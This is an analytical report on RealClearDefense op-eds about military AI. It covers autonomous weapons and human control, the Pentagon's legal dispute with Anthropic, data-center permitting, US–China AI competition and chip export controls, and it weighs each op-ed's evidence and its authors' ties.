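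CSIS would also widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That would bring software into a debate that is usually about drones and missiles. Ondrejka doesn't discuss weapons that choose their own targets. He promises that AI won't sacrifice "uniquely human decision-making capabilities", but doesn't explain how. A commander with minutes to decide on a plan that software has already run thousands of times has every reason to approve it, so the commander's decision would be a formality, much like the drone supervisor's veto.

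A July article in Small Wars Journal (2026), though not a RealClearDefense op-ed, gives a fuller version of the argument that Schwencke's side has to answer. It discusses a House bill on human authority over autonomous weapons. Swarms may move faster than a chain of command can respond, and adversaries may ignore limits that the United States adopts. The article therefore raises the question of which missions need real-time approval and which can run within bounds that a commander sets beforehand. Steckler worries instead that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could make wars easier to start.

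The same disagreement arises over international limits, though the views of RealClearDefense's contributors on these are undocumented. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a West Point center that studies the law of war, describes sharp divisions at UN talks in Geneva that ended on 6 March. Several states wanted binding language on human judgment and control. A month earlier, the United States, China, Russia and Israel had refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. On 21 November, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules over the next two years but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

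A writer who wants the Pentagon to buy drones faster could still support a treaty that also binds China and Russia, so a call for faster purchases doesn't show that the writer opposes a treaty.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) presented the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons. The Pentagon also labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

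The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and had denied it due process, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous blogger on naval affairs, cautions that most accounts of the dispute are second-hand or third-hand. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September.

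On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (Manney, 2026), a column in the conservative outlet PJ Media, presented the ruling as a defeat for the company's ethical limits. The majority's reasoning was narrower. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

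None of these commentators wrote for RealClearDefense, and its own contributors' op-eds offer only indirect hints about the dispute. West and Ecelbarger wrote a year before it began. Ondrejka's article appeared nine days before the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, and he doesn't mention the company. His warning against closed systems would appeal to officials who don't want to depend on one supplier's terms. But he also wants the military to adopt commercial improvements as companies deliver them, which would give those companies the kind of continuing influence over military AI that the government described in court as a risk.

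## What its contributors argue about technology competition with China

The RealClearDefense op-eds on China found in reprints and listings warn that the United States could lose its technological lead, but they propose different remedies. Three former senior officials want American towns to accept more data centers. Michael Groen wants Congress to act on the security of advanced chips. Owen West and Nathan Ecelbarger, whose op-ed is mainly about American drone makers, want Chinese drones out of the American market.

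### The case for data centers

Dunford, Townsend and Morell, in *AI isn’t the future of our national security. It’s the present*, make the broadest argument of the group. Joseph Dunford chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Frances Townsend advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, and Michael Morell was deputy director of the CIA. RealClearDefense published their op-ed in the first months of 2026. It mentions a contract from December 2025, and a reprint was online by 11 May. The argument runs in four steps:

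1. China is closing the gap in AI fast, and countries that move now will gain advantages that compound.
2. AI already helps American security, in weapons design, drones and cyber defense.
3. All of these uses depend on data centers and the power plants that supply them.
4. A town that approves a data center therefore strengthens the country, while conflicting state rules and slow permits help China.

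The authors offer little evidence for the first step. They call the margin "razor thin" and mention an "aggressive five-part plan" by China, but they don't list the five parts or measure the margin.

By late 2026, how China compared with the United States in AI depended on the measure. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and trailed the leading American models by some months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led the open-weight models on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That gap is small, but its size alone doesn't show that it is shrinking.

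The gap in chips may even be growing. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith told a Senate committee in June that China's best AI chips were falling further behind. Feith is a senior fellow at the hawkish Hudson Institute, so he has no obvious reason to play down the threat from China. On military use of AI, Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) put the American military ahead overall, though one analyst in Taiwan thought China may have overtaken it in AI for drone swarms.

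### Three examples of AI at work

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reprinted the full text under the title *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*. The article gives one main example for each use of AI.

The first is the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile. In 2025 its makers, Divergent Technologies and CoAspire, announced that AI-driven manufacturing had taken it from concept to flight-tested hardware in 16 weeks. Divergent also uses 3D printing and robotic assembly, and the op-ed doesn't separate the time these saved from the time AI saved.

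By the end, the op-ed makes the broader claim that "Weapons systems are fielded in weeks rather than years". But after a missile has flown in a test, the military still has to finish testing it, buy it in quantity and train people to use it before it is fielded. The 16 weeks don't include those stages, which account for much of the delay that the op-ed complains about.

Their drone example is the V-BAT, made by the American company Shield AI. They say it flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025 and coped with Russian jamming that grounded many other American drones. That figure doesn't measure how many missions succeeded, and it is tiny compared with the number of drones Ukraine produces each month. The V-BAT is mainly a reconnaissance aircraft, so its ability to fly through jamming doesn't make it an autonomous weapon.

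The cyber example is a State Department contract with Darktrace Federal from December 2025. The company's software is meant to detect and respond to attacks on the networks of the department's security bureau, which protects American diplomats in more than 170 countries. The contract shows that the department wanted the software, but the authors, writing at most about five months later, cite no attack that it has stopped. They nevertheless call the results of AI "already measurable".

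These examples show companies and government agencies putting AI to practical use, but they are much weaker evidence that AI has given the United States a military advantage over China.

### Whether these uses need new data centers

The V-BAT does not fit well with the argument for more data centers, because a drone that relied on a distant data center would need a radio link, which Russian jammers attack. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* explains the alternative, "edge AI", in which the model runs on the device and depends less on networks that an enemy can disrupt. Developers may need a data center to train the drone's software beforehand, but nothing in the op-ed suggests that a shortage of computing power has held them up.

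The missile's designers also need computers, but a country that wants thousands of missiles needs printers, factories, engines and explosives as well. Of the three, Darktrace's software most plausibly needs steady computing power, because it must monitor a worldwide network all day, but companies sold this kind of monitoring long before the current data center boom.

A stronger argument would have been that large language models and the AI agents built on them run mostly in data centers, and that a military using them for planning and intelligence could need far more capacity in wartime than in peacetime. Cory Ondrejka's proposal to run each war plan through thousands of simulations would add to the demand. Ma (2026) reports in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, considers data centers critical to national security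 and thinks a shortage of computing power would be "catastrophic".

Even if Deptula is right, it doesn't follow that "every permitting delay, is ultimately a choice to cede that future" to competitors such as China, as Dunford and his co-authors conclude in the op-ed. A company that can't build in one county can often build in another. Local refusals would affect the military balance if they added up to a national shortage and that shortage reached the armed forces instead of, say, slowing commercial chatbots. The authors don't name a delayed project or a conflicting state rule, or estimate how much delays have reduced capacity.

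They also leave out the reasons for local opposition. Ma describes Americans as "revolting" against data centers and the power plants that feed them. The op-ed presents a "yes" to these projects as patriotic but doesn't address who would pay for the power, which matters to residents who fear higher electricity bills.

### The authors' ties

All three authors have had ties to the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with a stake in this argument. Facebook, now Meta, launched the group to influence federal policy, and Meta is one of the world's largest builders of data centers. *Move Over Weapons Makers* (2022), an opinion piece on the left-wing news site Common Dreams, listed the three as members of the group's National Security Advisory Board.

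The same piece listed their ties to the defense industry in 2022. Dunford was on the board of Lockheed Martin, and Townsend was on the board of Leonardo DRS, which makes drones and other military equipment. Morell advised Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm for defense contractors. Some of these ties may have ended. None of them obviously explains the choice of examples, and praise for a CoAspire missile doesn't help Lockheed, which makes its own cruise missiles.

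The evidence that the ties to American Edge continued into 2026 is weak. *AI Promoter" American Edge's Dark Advisors*, a March 2026 post on the personal blog PEU Report, which is hostile to private equity, names Townsend as a current adviser but doesn't mention Dunford or Morell. Townsend's biography from With Honor, a group that promotes veterans in politics, lists her past job at the games company Activision Blizzard and her work for CBS, but not American Edge.

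American Edge's message closely resembles the op-ed's. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads over about five months. In the ads, it repeatedly warned that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States in AI.

American Edge has also given grants to other organizations, and Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that many of them then published white papers and op-eds with American Edge's message. The largest grant, $25,000, went to the Lexington Institute, whose writers have also appeared on RealClearDefense. Lexington disclosed the grant on the last page of the resulting report. There is no evidence that American Edge paid for or arranged the op-ed by Dunford, Townsend and Morell, who may simply agree with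 the group they advised.

The Daily Signal told readers of its reprint none of this. It labels each author "Contributor" and gives no biography with the op-ed. Its author pages for Joseph Dunford and Frances Townsend mention only their former government posts. The site does credit RealClearDefense and RealClearWire, and it says the op-ed doesn't represent its own views. RealClearDefense may have published fuller biographies with the original.

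### Chips and export controls

Dunford and his co-authors don't mention export controls, the government rules that require a license to sell or supply certain goods abroad, such as advanced AI chips. This omission is surprising, because if computing power matters as much as they believe, so does how much of it China can get.

RealClearPolitics' *Megaspeed Proves Congress Must Act on Chip Security* (2026) links to Michael Groen's RealClearDefense op-ed of 19 November, which it summarizes as arguing that smuggled chips give Chinese rivals "the American technology they cannot build". The listing gives no employer or biography for Groen, but he is probably the retired Marine general of the same name who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

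On the day of Groen's op-ed, Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* on how restricted chips had reached China and on Megaspeed, a fast-growing technology company in Singapore. Six days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations on it. The department was concerned that advanced AI chips were being diverted to China. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

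Groen's premise and the claim that China is closing the gap fast could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Chinese labs could be catching up in models partly because they can use American chips that Chinese factories can't match.

His title suggests support for the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to make exported chips harder to divert. Semafor reports that the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House Republican leaders to include it and two related bills in the annual defense legislation. The White House opposes the bills, so a RealClearDefense op-ed favoring tighter chip controls is hawkish on China without being pro-Trump.

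Better chip tracking wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without moving any chips. A US rule that took effect on the day of Groen's op-ed requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

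We found no RealClearDefense op-ed in favor of selling advanced chips to China, though one may exist. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, made the case for sales elsewhere after President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers, fund American research and keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology. ITIF objected only to the 25% fee on the sales, which it thought would undermine these benefits.

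Bresnick (2026) takes a view closer to Groen's in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. He thinks China's controls on rare earth exports frightened Washington into seeking calm, and that Washington may give up a lasting technological advantage for short-term stability.

The two sides differ on whether sales would slow China's chip industry more than they would speed up its AI. Evidence about Moonshot supports Groen and Bresnick, at least in the short run. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say the lab expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all remote access to Nvidia chips. But in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that delay can't secure a lasting American lead and wants to combine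 targeted controls with sustained investment at home.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for sales depends on how soon AI far beyond human ability arrives. If it is years away, American companies' place in the world market may be worth more than a temporary lead, but if it is close, a year's lead could be very valuable.

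### Is it a race?

Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) rejects the idea that the technology "race" has a finish line and a winner, citing Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. It describes incremental progress toward faster chips, which requires more and more energy, with no point at which a winner gains ultimate power. Ding adds that the countries that gain most from a new technology are those that use it across their economies, which need not be the countries that developed it first.

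AI has advanced too quickly in 2026 for "incremental" to describe it well. Ding's point is more convincing, and even the three examples that Dunford and his co-authors chose support it, since all are about using AI rather than building the most powerful model. But if use matters most, a shortage of data centers may not be the main obstacle, and building more would do little about the obstacles inside the military that Steckler describes.

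One RealClearDefense op-ed, from 10 May 2023, argues for more AI but starts from a stated concern to keep a crisis from spreading rather than from a race. Red Cell Partners reposted it as *With Adversaries Testing Us, AI Is Vital to National Security* (2023). Its authors, who claim 79 years of service between them, cite Russia's downing of an American drone and fears that China would arm Russian troops, and warn that the last thing anyone needs in a crisis is escalation. Red Cell starts and funds national security companies, so it has a business interest in the conclusion.

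Dunford and his co-authors only partly answer Mueller and Ding. They write that early advantages "compound over time" and that countries that hesitate will fall behind permanently, but they don't explain why. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones despite years of chip controls, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that falling behind is permanent. To answer the critics, they would need to show how a small lead grows, for example by arguing that AI speeds up AI research, so a lab a few months ahead keeps extending its lead. If so, large exports of advanced chips to China would matter much more than a delayed building permit.
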